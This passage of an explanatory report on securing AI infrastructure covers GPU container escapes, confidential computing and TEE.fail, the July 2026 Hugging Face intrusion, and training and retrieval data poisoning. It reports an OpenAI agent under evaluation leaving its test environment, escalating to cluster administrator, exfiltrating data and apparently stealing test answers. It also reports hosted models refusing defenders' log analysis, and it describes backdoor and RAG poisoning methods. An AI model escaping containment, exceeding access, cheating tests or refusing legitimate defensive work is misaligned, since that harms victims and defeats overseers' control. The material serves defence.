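Nobody appears to have reported criminal use of NVIDIAScape. According to GCVE, CISA recorded its exploitation status as "none" on 18 July 2025, but that was only a day after Wiz published, so it is weak evidence about the following months. For the 2026 flaw, OffSeq listed no known exploitation and no public exploit code on 13 November 2026.

An attacker with root can delete the host's logs, so some attacks may have gone unnoticed. There is reason to expect fewer attacks than on Ray, because the ShadowRay attackers could search the internet for victims automatically, whereas an attacker using NVIDIAScape has to open an account with a provider or persuade a victim to run an image. Someone who only wants to mine cryptocurrency has easier targets. The flaw would be most useful for stealing a particular neighbour's model or data, and the thief would have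 little reason to draw attention to the theft.

### Patching, dedicated nodes and virtual machines

Patching costs the least and closes the known holes, but it did not protect anyone between the discovery of a flaw and its repair. Because the September 2024 fix was incomplete, operators who followed NVIDIA's advice remained exposed for more than four months. A company that runs only its own workloads can also use admission control to reject images from unknown sources, but a provider that lets customers run any image cannot rely on this.

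Dedicated nodes keep each tenant on separate machines, so a container escape exposes no other tenant on that host. However, if the insurer needs two GPUs and the provider's machines have eight, six sit idle and someone has to pay for them. Dedicated nodes also do little to limit credentials that work across the cluster. At Paperspace, a customer with its own node could still have used the credentials on it to reach the other 726 nodes.

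Wiz recommends a third approach, which is to put at least one strong barrier between workloads whose owners do not trust each other. One such barrier is a virtual machine, which has its own operating system kernel. The open-source project Kata Containers starts a small virtual machine for each pod, and Kubernetes still manages the pod as usual. If the GPU helper runs inside that virtual machine, an image that subverts it gains root access only there, where the only files are its own.

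The barrier uses extra memory and takes work to set up. GPUs exchange data with each other and with network cards over fast direct connections. For software to keep using these connections, the virtual machine has to reproduce the host's layout, according to Superuser, the OpenInfra Foundation's online magazine. Sharing one GPU between several virtual machines requires more software, which has its own flaws. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) reported that on 30 September 2026 NVIDIA disclosed 114 vulnerabilities in its GPU drivers and virtual GPU product, including at least one critical vulnerability in the virtual GPU product.

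Sandboxes that isolate less than a full virtual machine have a mixed record against such escapes. Ben-Sasson and Riancho recommend gVisor, a Google program that sits between a container and the host's kernel. But Wiz had already found that CVE-2024-0132 could also bring host files into a gVisor sandbox, because the GPU helper ran outside the sandbox and its errors were not contained. The last step to full control did not work unchanged on some systems.

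Running each pod in its own virtual machine is the best of these remedies for a provider with many customers, because it limits the damage from undiscovered flaws. The insurer runs its own images on its own cluster, so it could reasonably settle for prompt patching and credentials with limited permissions.

### Confidential computing: keeping data from the host

A virtual machine protects the host and neighbouring workloads from the workload inside it, but root on the host can normally read the virtual machine's memory. An intruder who reaches the host by another route, or a dishonest employee of the provider, can therefore still copy the weights.

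Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. It uses a trusted execution environment (TEE), which the processor isolates from the rest of the machine, including the host's operating system. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP do this for whole virtual machines. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the host never holds, so someone with root access to the host can read only encrypted data.

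An AI workload also needs this protection on the GPU. NVIDIA has offered it since the H100 generation. The GPU starts in a confidential state in which the host cannot read its memory, and the data and commands the processor sends it are encrypted. On the newer B200 systems that Asad and Grunseid tested, the links between GPUs are encrypted too.

The insurer, however, cannot see the provider's machine. A dishonest host could start an ordinary virtual machine and merely report that it is confidential. Attestation addresses this by making the machine prove its state before it receives anything secret. In the arrangement that NVIDIA's *Attestation* describes, it works roughly as follows:

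1. As the virtual machine starts, the processor records measurements, which are cryptographic fingerprints of the software it loads.
2. A program inside the virtual machine collects signed reports from the processor and the GPU. The signatures trace back to keys that the manufacturers control.
3. The program sends the reports to a verifier, which should run somewhere the host cannot interfere with it.
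4. The verifier checks the signatures, compares the measurements with approved values and applies the insurer's policy.
5. If everything matches, a key broker releases the key to the model, and the virtual machine decrypts the weights inside its protected memory.

The comparison in step 4 is easy to neglect. Valid signatures prove that the reports came from a genuine TEE but, as the hosting provider kvant's *Who verifies the verifier?* (2026) explains, not that the workload inside it can be trusted. An attacker can run malicious software on a genuine confidential machine, and only checking against the list of approved measurements will expose it.

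Confidential Containers, a CNCF project, brings this to Kubernetes. It runs each pod in a Kata virtual machine inside a TEE and supplies the verifier and key broker, together called Trustee. According to Red Hat (2026), tenants then no longer have to trust the host, the software that runs its virtual machines or the cluster's operators. GPU support is recent. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* dates the first general release of its design for confidential GPU pods to May 2026.

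With this in place, the insurer could keep its model encrypted in the storage bucket, on the node's disk and in the registry. A neighbour who became root on the host would find an encrypted file and no key, but could still shut the pod down. The protection also does not cover mistakes inside the TEE. If a flaw in the inference server lets a user read files, that user will be able to read decrypted ones.

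### What it costs in speed

Recent measurements of the slowdown from confidential mode differ widely, mainly because of software. Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, ran a machine that had eight B200 GPUs and Intel TDX with confidential mode on and off. With careful configuration, confidential mode reduced throughput by about 1.5% on four GPUs and about 3% on eight when serving a model with 229 billion weights. With standard serving software, the loss was 30 to 40% in some configurations. Training on eight GPUs was 10 to 13% slower.

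The researchers traced the slowdown to communication, since calculations on the GPU ran at almost full speed. Each instruction from the processor to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode, and generating one word can involve hundreds of instructions. In a synthetic test with 181 instructions per step, confidential mode made each step 2.4 times as long. When the researchers bundled the whole step into a single submission, the slowdown fell to 4%. The rest of the slowdown comes from encrypting traffic between GPUs, so training, in which GPUs constantly exchange results, is slowed more.

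Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested a setup closer to what a customer can rent today, a single H100 on Google Cloud. Confidential mode reduced throughput by about 15% for a model of 7 billion weights and 17% for one of 30 billion. The paper reports these gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because it calculates them against the slower, confidential figure. The wait for the first word of an answer grew by 22% and 28%. The larger model also reached its limit sooner, at about 32 simultaneous requests instead of 40.

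Wang and colleagues advise initially reserving 15 to 25% more capacity, a safer basis for a budget than the 1 to 3% that specialists achieved after tuning. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the time needed for attestation and for starting a confidential virtual machine, which matters to a service that adds and removes copies of a model throughout the day.

### TEE.fail

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company van Schaik showed how someone with physical access to a server could defeat these protections, using an attack they called TEE.fail.

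Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its socket and lets an observer record the traffic. Earlier work put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. They spent under $1,000, using second-hand parts, tweezers, a simple soldering iron and an outdated logic analyser (an instrument that records digital signals). TEE.fail was the first attack of this kind on DDR5, the memory in current servers. Two earlier attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked on the older DDR4.

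The attack exploits the processors' use of deterministic encryption, which is efficient for large amounts of memory. The same data written to the same place always produces the same encrypted result, so an observer who cannot decrypt the memory directly can still notice when a value repeats. The researchers built a dictionary of encrypted values they could recognise, then watched Intel's attestation software use its secret key to sign a report. The sequence of values the software fetched from memory revealed the key.

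The circuit board could observe only one memory channel, so they also altered the host's operating system to place the data they wanted on that channel and to pause the protected software at the right moments. The attacker therefore needs root access to the host and time alone with the hardware. A dishonest operator has both, but a neighbouring tenant who escapes from a container has only root access.

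The Intel key came from a fully updated machine that passed every check. The researchers could use it to sign false reports that any computer was a genuine TDX machine. They passed NVIDIA's attestation without extracting a key from its GPUs, by presenting a GPU report from a different computer as their own while running a language-model application with no protection. On AMD's newest server processors, they extracted signing keys from software inside a confidential virtual machine.

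For the insurer, the forged reports are the most serious result. With a key taken from another Intel machine, a thief could ask the key broker for the model's key without touching the server that runs the model. A broker that accepted any genuine Intel processor would grant the request.

Intel and AMD replied that their products do not promise protection against the attack. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel confirms that the research extends to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and to Xeon 6, and says the research does not change its position on physical attacks. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no mitigations. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that an update cannot change how existing processors encrypt memory, so those processors will keep the weakness.

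The companies had stated this limit beforehand, as Anyscale had with Ray's open job interface, but in both cases customers relied on more than the maker had promised. The cloud operator's staff are the people with physical access to the servers, even though confidential computing is often described as removing the need to trust the operator.

Confidential computing still protects against an intruder who controls the host only through software, which is the most that NVIDIAScape and the toolkit's other flaws allow. To guard against forged reports, Chuang and colleagues suggest that customers check where a machine is, or release keys only to processors known to be in a secure building. Several blockchain services, whose participants often run the machines themselves, have begun to do this. The insurer could add the same condition to its key broker's policy. It would then be trusting the data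 centre's locks and staff, and a key stolen from a processor elsewhere could no longer be used to unlock its model.

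## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026: a dataset that ran code in the cluster

Hugging Face runs a model hub, a public website where people share models, datasets and small applications called Spaces. In July 2026 an intruder uploaded a dataset that caused one of the company's programs to reveal its credentials and then run the intruder's code. The intruder then gained administrator access to several of the company's Kubernetes clusters. The intruder needed only permission to upload a file, not an open job interface or a container of its own.

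Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that the intruder was a set of OpenAI models under evaluation that had left their test environment. The models worked as an agent, choosing actions, carrying them out through software and using the results to choose the next ones, without a person approving each step. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). On 27 July it published a much more detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), which includes the company's own configuration mistakes.

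### Why a hub opens strangers' datasets

The hub opens new datasets, converts them to a common format and builds searchable previews so that visitors can see a few rows before downloading the whole dataset. Processing workers in Kubernetes pods do this automatically because there are too many uploads for staff to check by hand.

Datasets come in many formats, so the uploader can include a configuration, a short text that lists the files and how to read them. A program on the worker, called a loader, follows the configuration, so the uploader is in effect giving instructions to a program inside the company's network. This is harmless as long as the loader opens only the uploader's own files, but if it will open files anywhere, a stranger can choose which ones it reads.

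The agent first tried to make the loader fetch web addresses, including one for the cloud provider's metadata service, from which a machine gets its temporary credentials. The loader had a list of permitted addresses and rejected every attempt. According to Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026), an analysis of the timeline by a company that sells identity security, the agent then turned to files on the worker's disk, which the list did not cover.

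The agent found two ways in. One used HDF5, a format for large scientific datasets that lets a file point to raw data stored in a separate file. The agent uploaded HDF5 files that pointed to files on the worker, and the loader returned their contents as if they were part of the dataset. This revealed the worker's source code and its environment variables, which included cloud keys and a database password.

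The other weakness allowed template injection. A template is text with gaps that a program fills by evaluating small expressions. The agent put such an expression in a part of the configuration that should have held a number. The loader evaluated it, which ran the agent's Python code on the worker. As in SQL injection, the program treated untrusted data as an instruction.

Hugging Face's first notice described both weaknesses as ways to run code. Elastic, which sells security monitoring, points out that the later timeline corrects this, since the HDF5 weakness only exposed files. Monitoring software that looks for unexpected programs starting on a worker could have caught the template injection, but it would probably have missed the credential theft, because the loader was only reading files.

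Hugging Face says AI platforms are "uniquely exposed" in the data-processing pipeline. The exposure is real but not unique, because any website that converts uploaded documents or images also runs complicated software on strangers' files. AI platforms process an unusual variety of formats, though, and may secure this processing less carefully. In SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says these pipelines get almost no security scrutiny.

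Unlike a poisoned dataset, this one did its damage before any model could train on it. The insurer's workers face a similar but smaller risk, because a claimant controls a letter's contents, and perhaps its file format, but not the configuration of the program that reads it.

### Protecting the worker

Both weaknesses were in convenience features, according to *Hugging Face Hacked* (Chizhik, 2026). Chizhik argues that a company processing outside data needs the controls it would use for a build runner, a machine that compiles and tests code and is therefore expected to run code its owner did not write.

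Two complementary controls would have helped. A sandbox such as Kata Containers separates the worker from the node, but it would not have protected the cloud keys and the password, because they were inside the pod with the loader. The second control is to keep long-lived secrets out of the pod. A worker needs to read one dataset and write one result, so a credential that allows only this and expires within minutes would have been of little use to anyone who stole it.

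### From one pod to the whole node

The records that investigators recovered cover about four and a half days, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. They contain 17,613 actions, according to Hugging Face's replay of the incident, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*. Not all of these were attacks on Hugging Face. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that the agent entered the company's production systems only on 11 July and spent about two and a half days there. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of the actions failed.

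The busiest day was Saturday 11 July, with 7,677 actions. That morning the agent read the worker's service account token, which Kubernetes places in every pod unless an operator turns this off. A worker that never contacts Kubernetes doesn't need this token.

The agent also contacted the metadata service again. It was now running its own code, so the loader's list of permitted addresses no longer blocked it. It obtained the node's cloud credentials, which carried more permissions than the worker's own. Operators don't need to buy anything to block pods from reaching the metadata service, and Delinea considers this block the most valuable single change Hugging Face could have made.

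On Amazon's managed Kubernetes service, a node authenticates to the cluster with its cloud credentials. The agent now held those credentials, so the cluster accepted it as the node. The agent then requested new tokens for the storage driver, a component that attaches disks to pods. The driver's role allowed it to create pods anywhere in the cluster, which seems far more access than attaching disks requires. A narrower role would have made those tokens much less useful.

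At 19:53 the agent created a privileged pod with the host's file system mounted inside it, which gave it root access to the node. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* adds that the agent then ran copies of its software on eleven nodes, and that these copies restarted themselves when stopped. An admission rule that rejects privileged pods and pods that mount the host's files would have blocked this step, but Hugging Face had no such rule. The agent could escape from its container without a flaw like NVIDIAScape because Kubernetes created the pod it requested.

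*Privilege escalation in AWS Elastic Kubernetes Service* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2023) had described the same route from pod to node three years earlier. Human attackers also steal pod tokens. *Kubernetes attack surface explodes* (Van Klinken, 2026) reports that Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, found signs of such theft in 22% of cloud environments in 2025. In one case that year, North Korean hackers used a developer's cloud session to start a pod in a cryptocurrency exchange's cluster. They took an administrator's token from that pod and stole millions in cryptocurrency.

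### From one cluster to several

Six minutes after becoming root, the agent logged in to an internal database with the password it had found on the worker. Later that evening it read the cluster's secrets, including one that held 136 keys. Kubernetes can restrict a role to particular secrets but not to particular keys within a secret, so anyone who can read one key in a secret can read them all. Hugging Face traces everything the agent did afterwards to this read.

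Two of the keys gave the agent much more access. One let new machines join Hugging Face's private network, which ran on software from Tailscale. The agent used it to enrol 181 devices, which could reach the part of the network where Hugging Face tested its software. Tailscale found no flaw in its product. The key was long-lived and reusable, and Tailscale argues that a temporary credential could have replaced it. Tailscale has an interest in that diagnosis because it sells a tool that it says would have kept all 136 keys out of reach, but the advice is standard.

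The other key belonged to an internal connector, a service that relays requests to the company's clusters. Hugging Face had given the connector the same credential for many clusters and had placed it in `system:masters`, a built-in Kubernetes group whose members can do anything. At 22:43 the agent used the credential to become an administrator of two clusters within one second. It then reached most of the other clusters that trusted the connector in the same way. If each cluster had had its own credential with a limited role, the theft of one credential would have exposed only part of one cluster.

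Delinea divides the route into twelve steps. In ten of them the agent read or used a credential or other information that it could already reach, and in the other two it used such a credential to create new credentials, so it never had to break a login. Like Tailscale, Delinea sells products for this problem, but its account relies on mistakes that Hugging Face itself described. Delinea counts only 271 actions in the phases in which the agent moved through the internal systems. A skilled person could have followed the same path, but would have needed far more time for the thousands of failed attempts that accompanied it.

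### Getting data out

Egress control could have made the intrusion harder to run, but this was a difficult case because the agent used ordinary public services instead of its own server. It sent instructions and results through services that included text-sharing sites and one that records web requests. A rule that let processing workers contact only the addresses they needed would have blocked these services.

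The agent also hid compressed data in public datasets on the Hugging Face hub, which a processing worker may well need to access. According to noze, it sent traffic through a Space that forwarded web requests when a direct outbound connection was blocked. An egress rule based on addresses cannot distinguish a worker's normal upload from a stolen file going to the same site. Separating the two would require limiting the worker's credential to the dataset it is processing.

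Outside evidence confirms that files were stolen. SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored report, describes two public repositories that the agent used for storage. A threat-monitoring service catalogued 544 objects there and retrieved 510 of them, including stolen files that were largely intact. The uploads spanned less than nine hours of the campaign.

### What the agent reached, and what it changed

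According to the timeline's summary, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agent accessed was five datasets. Their names and files suggested they held challenges and solutions from security tests for AI models. Hugging Face believes the agent was trying to cheat on such a test by stealing the answers.

Five datasets is a small number, but it describes customer content only. The agent got much further into the company's internal systems.

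| Asset | Access the agent gained | What Hugging Face found |
|---|---|---|
| Customer datasets | Read five | No other customer datasets affected |
| Search records of the dataset service | Read operational data | No other customer records read |
| Internal database of the dataset service | Logged in and read | No writes, and no sign of bulk copying |
| Company source code | Permission to change some repositories | No unauthorised changes |
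| Container images and software packages | A possible route through the source code | Published files matched the expected ones |
| The hub's main database | None, as connections timed out | Not reached |
| Public models and Spaces | No known access | No evidence of tampering |

Several controls worked without anyone having to notice the intruder. The cloud provider's permissions denied every change the agent tried to make through the node's role, though the agent had marked the destructive requests as simulations. Other permissions blocked 84 operations against stores of credentials and keys. When the agent opened a proposed code change to test the company's automated build system, the rules on what that system may run stopped the agent from going further.

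### How investigators can tell that nothing was altered

The check on container images and packages uses a digest, a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. Changing even one byte produces a different digest. Hugging Face compared the digests of its published files with the expected ones, and they matched. The match is evidence against tampering only if the intruder could not have changed the list of expected digests or altered the source code before the build.

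Investigators therefore check the source code too. A version-control system records every change and the account that made it, so reviewers can look for changes that no employee recognises. Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes to its code, branches or automated workflows. The hub keeps a similar history for each model and dataset. A change made with a user's stolen token would appear there as the user's own, so reviewers also need to know which tokens the intruder held and where requests came from.

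For the internal database, the evidence is an audit log that showed no writes from the affected nodes during the intrusion. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* warns that a log showing no bulk copying does not prove that nothing was taken, and that the agent may have had permission to alter a package even though no altered package was published. noze also notes that the timeline is the victim's own account, not an independent investigation. Even so, Hugging Face could say much more about tampering than the ShadowRay victims, because it had records from before the intrusion to compare against.

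### Why write access to a hub would matter

Suppose the insurer downloads its open language model from the hub and always takes the newest version. An intruder who could change that model's files would get an altered model into the insurer's cluster without attacking the insurer. Everyone else who downloaded the model would receive the altered version too. The insurer can guard against later changes by requesting one exact version and checking its digest, but this does not help if that version was already altered.

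Datasets and the scripts that load them carry a similar risk. Rapid7, a security company, argues that they often behave like executable code, so AI pipelines are part of the software supply chain. Hugging Face's own packages are also a risk, since an altered one would run on the machines of developers who installed it.

The agent also stole a signing key that one of the company's services used to issue identity tokens. With the key, the agent could forge valid tokens with nothing in them to mark them as fake. Hugging Face saw the agent use forged tokens only to read the agent's own private datasets. A more hostile intruder might have tried to impersonate other users.

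### Detection and the models that refused to help

Several of Hugging Face's security tools detected the intrusion. A language model that sorts the company's security alerts connected their signals and identified an attack, but the system did not rate the alert highly enough to call the engineers on duty, which delayed the response over a weekend. Staff traced the activity to the dataset workers and cut off access on Monday 13 July.

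Hugging Face then had to work out what the agent had taken. Reading more than 17,000 actions by hand would have taken days, so the company gave the logs to leading AI models through their makers' commercial services. The services' safety guardrails blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work.

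Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. The analysis then took hours and uncovered secrets that a simpler automated scan of the captured traffic had missed. Because the agent had compressed and scrambled its data, that scan found only about a quarter of the secrets that analysts recovered after reproducing the encoding.

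Hugging Face advises companies to prepare for incidents by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves. It says it is not arguing against safety measures on hosted models, which cannot tell a defender from an attacker by the text alone. SC Media reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have programmes that give approved security teams access to their most capable models for this kind of work. A company would need to join before an emergency, and its logs, including any stolen passwords in them, would still go to an outside provider.

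Hugging Face's responders also noticed signs in the logs that the intruder was not human. Elastic lists some of them, such as repeating an action that had already succeeded or following a skilled move with a malformed command. Elastic recommends using such signs to help interpret other alerts, but not as sufficient grounds for blocking activity. A person running a badly written script could produce some of the same patterns.

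### Repairs

Hugging Face closed both weaknesses in the loader, rebuilt the compromised nodes and tightened admission control. It also blocked pods from reaching the metadata service and replaced the connector's shared credential with a separate one for each cluster, according to Forkast. Serious alerts now reach an engineer within minutes, any day of the week.

Replacing credentials was probably the largest job. Hugging Face changed all the keys and passwords its infrastructure used, even on clusters the agent had not entered, and rebuilt one central cluster from scratch as a precaution. Delinea attributes the scale of this work to the use of long-lived keys shared by many systems. When such a key is stolen, the victim cannot easily show which systems the thief did not use it on, and has to assume the thief used it on all of them. Hugging Face also advised its users to replace their access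 tokens.

Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, records that OpenAI found stolen credentials during its own investigation and contacted Hugging Face on 20 July for help revoking them. Hugging Face had already revoked them, before it knew who the intruder was.

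## The 250-document experiment: poisoning training data and retrieval data

The dataset in the Hugging Face intrusion did its damage by running code. Poisoned data can do harm without running any.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of very different sizes. The paper was published in October 2025 by a team from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models) and the Alan Turing Institute (Britain's national institute for data science and AI). Its results are evidence against the general assumption among researchers that poisoning a model required control of a fixed percentage of its training data, which for a large model could mean hundreds of thousands of documents.

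### Teaching a model to produce gibberish

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text, mostly from the web. Souly and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They used about 20 tokens per weight, a ratio that earlier research had found to make good use of computing power, so the largest model was trained on about 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, to see whether more clean data would dilute the poison.

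The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and several hundred random tokens. A model that learned this pattern would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. The researchers trained three models for each combination of model size, amount of training data and number of poisoned documents, for a total of 72.

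The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is low for predictable text and high for random text. They had each model continue 300 excerpts with and without the trigger, then compared the results. An increase in perplexity of more than 50 meant noticeably degraded text. With 250 documents, the increase passed 200 at every model size by the end of training, but 100 documents did not reliably produce the backdoor in any model.

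In Anthropic's charts, the results varied more between model sizes with 250 documents than with 500, where all four sizes followed nearly the same curve. With 250, the smallest model learned the backdoor last and ended at an increase of about 240, while the larger ones reached 400 or more.

### Why the number matters more than the percentage

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so for the largest model:

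- 250 documents × 1,680 tokens = 420,000 poisoned tokens
- 420,000 ÷ 260 billion = 0.0000016, or 0.00016% of the training data

The same documents made up 0.0035% of the roughly 12 billion tokens used to train the 600-million-parameter model. The poison still worked in the largest model, where it was about 22 times more diluted.

Earlier experiments had typically poisoned 0.1% of the data. For the largest model, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same length. Attackers who needed to poison a fixed percentage would have to plant more documents as training sets grew, but if a fixed number is enough, their work stays the same while developers collect text from more places where attackers could plant them.

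Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn more from each example, which could offset the dilution. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because changing the amount of clean data for a model of the same size also made little difference.

The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed. This experiment is closer to the insurer's situation, because the insurer fine-tunes an open model on its own letters and case notes.

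### Harder backdoors and later training

The backdoor made the models produce gibberish, which is a nuisance but doesn't steal anything. The largest model tested had 13 billion weights, far fewer than the leading commercial models. The team did not test whether the pretraining backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they state that they did not demonstrate a complete attack. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the result makes poisoning more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could train a leading model to steal data.

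*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by a team that includes two of the original researchers, tested a more dangerous behaviour. The team pretrained models with up to 4 billion weights on poisoned text and then turned them into agents that operate a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program. After pretraining, the models went through three further stages of training on clean data.

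The table shows results for a trigger made of unusual characters. Success means the agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts at the same prompt. Each row is a single training run.

| Poisoned documents | Model weights | Training tokens | Prompts on which the backdoor worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0% |
| 2,500 | 4 billion | 100 billion | 1.4% |
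| 50,000 | 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.8% |
| 50,000 | 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 20.8% |
| About 500,000 | 4 billion | 100 billion | 20.0% |

The backdoor never worked in any other run with 250 documents, including one with a 4-billion-weight model and a different trigger. So 250 documents, which are enough to produce gibberish, are not enough for this behaviour, at least in models of this size. The two runs with 50,000 documents suggest that the percentage of poisoned documents might matter too, since the attack was much weaker in the larger training set. But single runs are a poor guide, because success ranged from 3.8% to 20% when the researchers repeated the run in the last row with different random starting points.

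The attack worked much better with a more ordinary trigger, any file path containing a particular company's name. With about 500,000 documents, the 4-billion-weight agent issued the command in about half of all attempts, and at least once on 92.7% of prompts. An attacker need not deliver this trigger, because the victim's own request contains it. The poisoned documents looked like forum answers or technical notes that mentioned the harmful step as routine practice. They worked better than sample conversations that showed an agent taking the step.

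Larger models were more vulnerable in these tests. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found the reverse for a poison that had no trigger and nudged models to prefer one company to its rival. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion weights, poisoning 0.1% of the data raised the preference by 19 percentage points after pretraining, but by only 2.6 points after training as an assistant. Smaller models kept more of the effect. The results may differ because clean training data rarely includes a backdoor's trigger, so the model has little chance to unlearn the response.

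In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) contradict the fixed-number rule for one kind of fine-tuning attack. They instructed a model to love a chosen subject, such as Catholicism, and had it write short answers to everyday questions. They then removed every answer that seemed to refer to the subject, but other models trained on the rest still picked up the preference. Using 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as using 4,000 out of 10,000, so the attack's success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples.

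An attacker who wants to lower a model's overall quality also seems to need to poison a percentage of the training data, not a fixed number of documents. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) finds that the loss of quality grows with the poisoned share of the data. These experiments suggest that a small fixed number of poisoned documents can be enough to train a simple response to a rare trigger, while changing a model's behaviour broadly requires poisoning a larger share of its training data.

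### Getting documents into a public dataset

Anthropic argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting documents into the training data, not producing enough of them. An attacker who could guarantee that a developer would include one page could make that page longer.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to poison public datasets. One exploits the fact that many image datasets are only lists of web addresses and captions, so each user downloads the images separately. When a website's domain name expires, anyone can buy it and serve different images from the old addresses. The researchers calculated that controlling at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 400 million images, would have cost $60 a year. In their tests, 1,000 altered images made a model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time.

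The other method relies on timing. Wikipedia regularly publishes copies of all its articles, and developers train on these copies. The software copies articles in a predictable order, so a vandal can change a page minutes before it is copied. Even if volunteers soon undo the edit, it stays in the published copy. The researchers warned the maintainers of ten datasets, and six now follow their recommendations for checking that files have not changed. The researchers also looked for signs that anyone had already used the expired-domain method on two datasets, and found none.

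Graf and colleagues studied a cheaper route, comments on ordinary websites. They inserted comments into saved copies of pages and ran the pages through the steps that developers use to prepare web text. About 3.4% of pages had comments, 72% of the inserted comments survived the extraction of text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters:

0.034 × 0.72 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

To get 250 poisoned pages into a training set at that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, which automated software makes feasible. But the inserted comments averaged fewer than 40 words, far shorter than the 1,680-token documents in the 2025 experiment, so 250 of them might not have the same effect. Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish-style poison but preserved about two-thirds of the misleading claims.

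### Access inside the platform

Someone who can write to the insurer's storage bucket doesn't face these odds. The 420,000 tokens in the experiment come to roughly two megabytes of text, which would be easy to overlook among several years of letters. Egress control doesn't prevent this, because the file is inbound.

The processing workers need this write access, and engineers who maintain the pipeline often have it too. An intruder who steals a credential from either gains the same access.

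An attacker can also poison training data through a labelling queue, which is a list of examples waiting for people to classify them or to write the answers a model should learn. Companies often hire contractors for this work, and Souly and colleagues note that an attacker could infiltrate them, though researchers have studied this possibility less than poisoning through the web. The attacker would need only a contractor's ordinary account, because contractors add examples as part of their job.

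Checking the examples automatically may not help much. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes poisoned examples designed to extract proprietary data from the finished model. The paper reports that when 100 of them were mixed with 5,040 ordinary ones, most of the filters tested found none, and the best missed more than half. The poisoned examples resembled normal questions and answers on the right subject.

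### Poisoning the documents a model consults

With RAG, an attacker can instead poison the documents that the insurer's model consults for each answer.

A program called a retriever converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a question arrives, the retriever converts it as well and gives each passage a score:

score = similarity between the question's embedding and the passage's embedding

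The system passes the highest-scoring passages, often five, to the language model along with the question. A poisoned passage must therefore score high enough to be retrieved and also cause the model to give the attacker's answer.

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) met each condition with a separate part of the text. One part repeated the expected question, which made the whole text score highly. The other, written by a language model, was a short invented account that supported the false answer. The attacker has to predict the question but doesn't need access to the insurer's model, retriever or other documents.

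The researchers tried this on 100 factual questions with a database of 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages, adding five poisoned texts for each question. Google's PaLM 2 then gave the attacker's answer 97% of the time, and the other seven models they tested did so between 88% and 97% of the time. With PaLM 2, using only the invented passage lowered the success rate to 69%, and using only the repeated question lowered it to 3%.

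These conditions favoured the attacker. The retriever passed five texts to the model and the attacker had planted five, so nearly everything the model read about the question was false. A system that reads more passages can be harder to mislead. *TRIS* (2026) reports that with the retriever set to 50 passages, one poisoned document per question never succeeded, while five succeeded 66% of the time.

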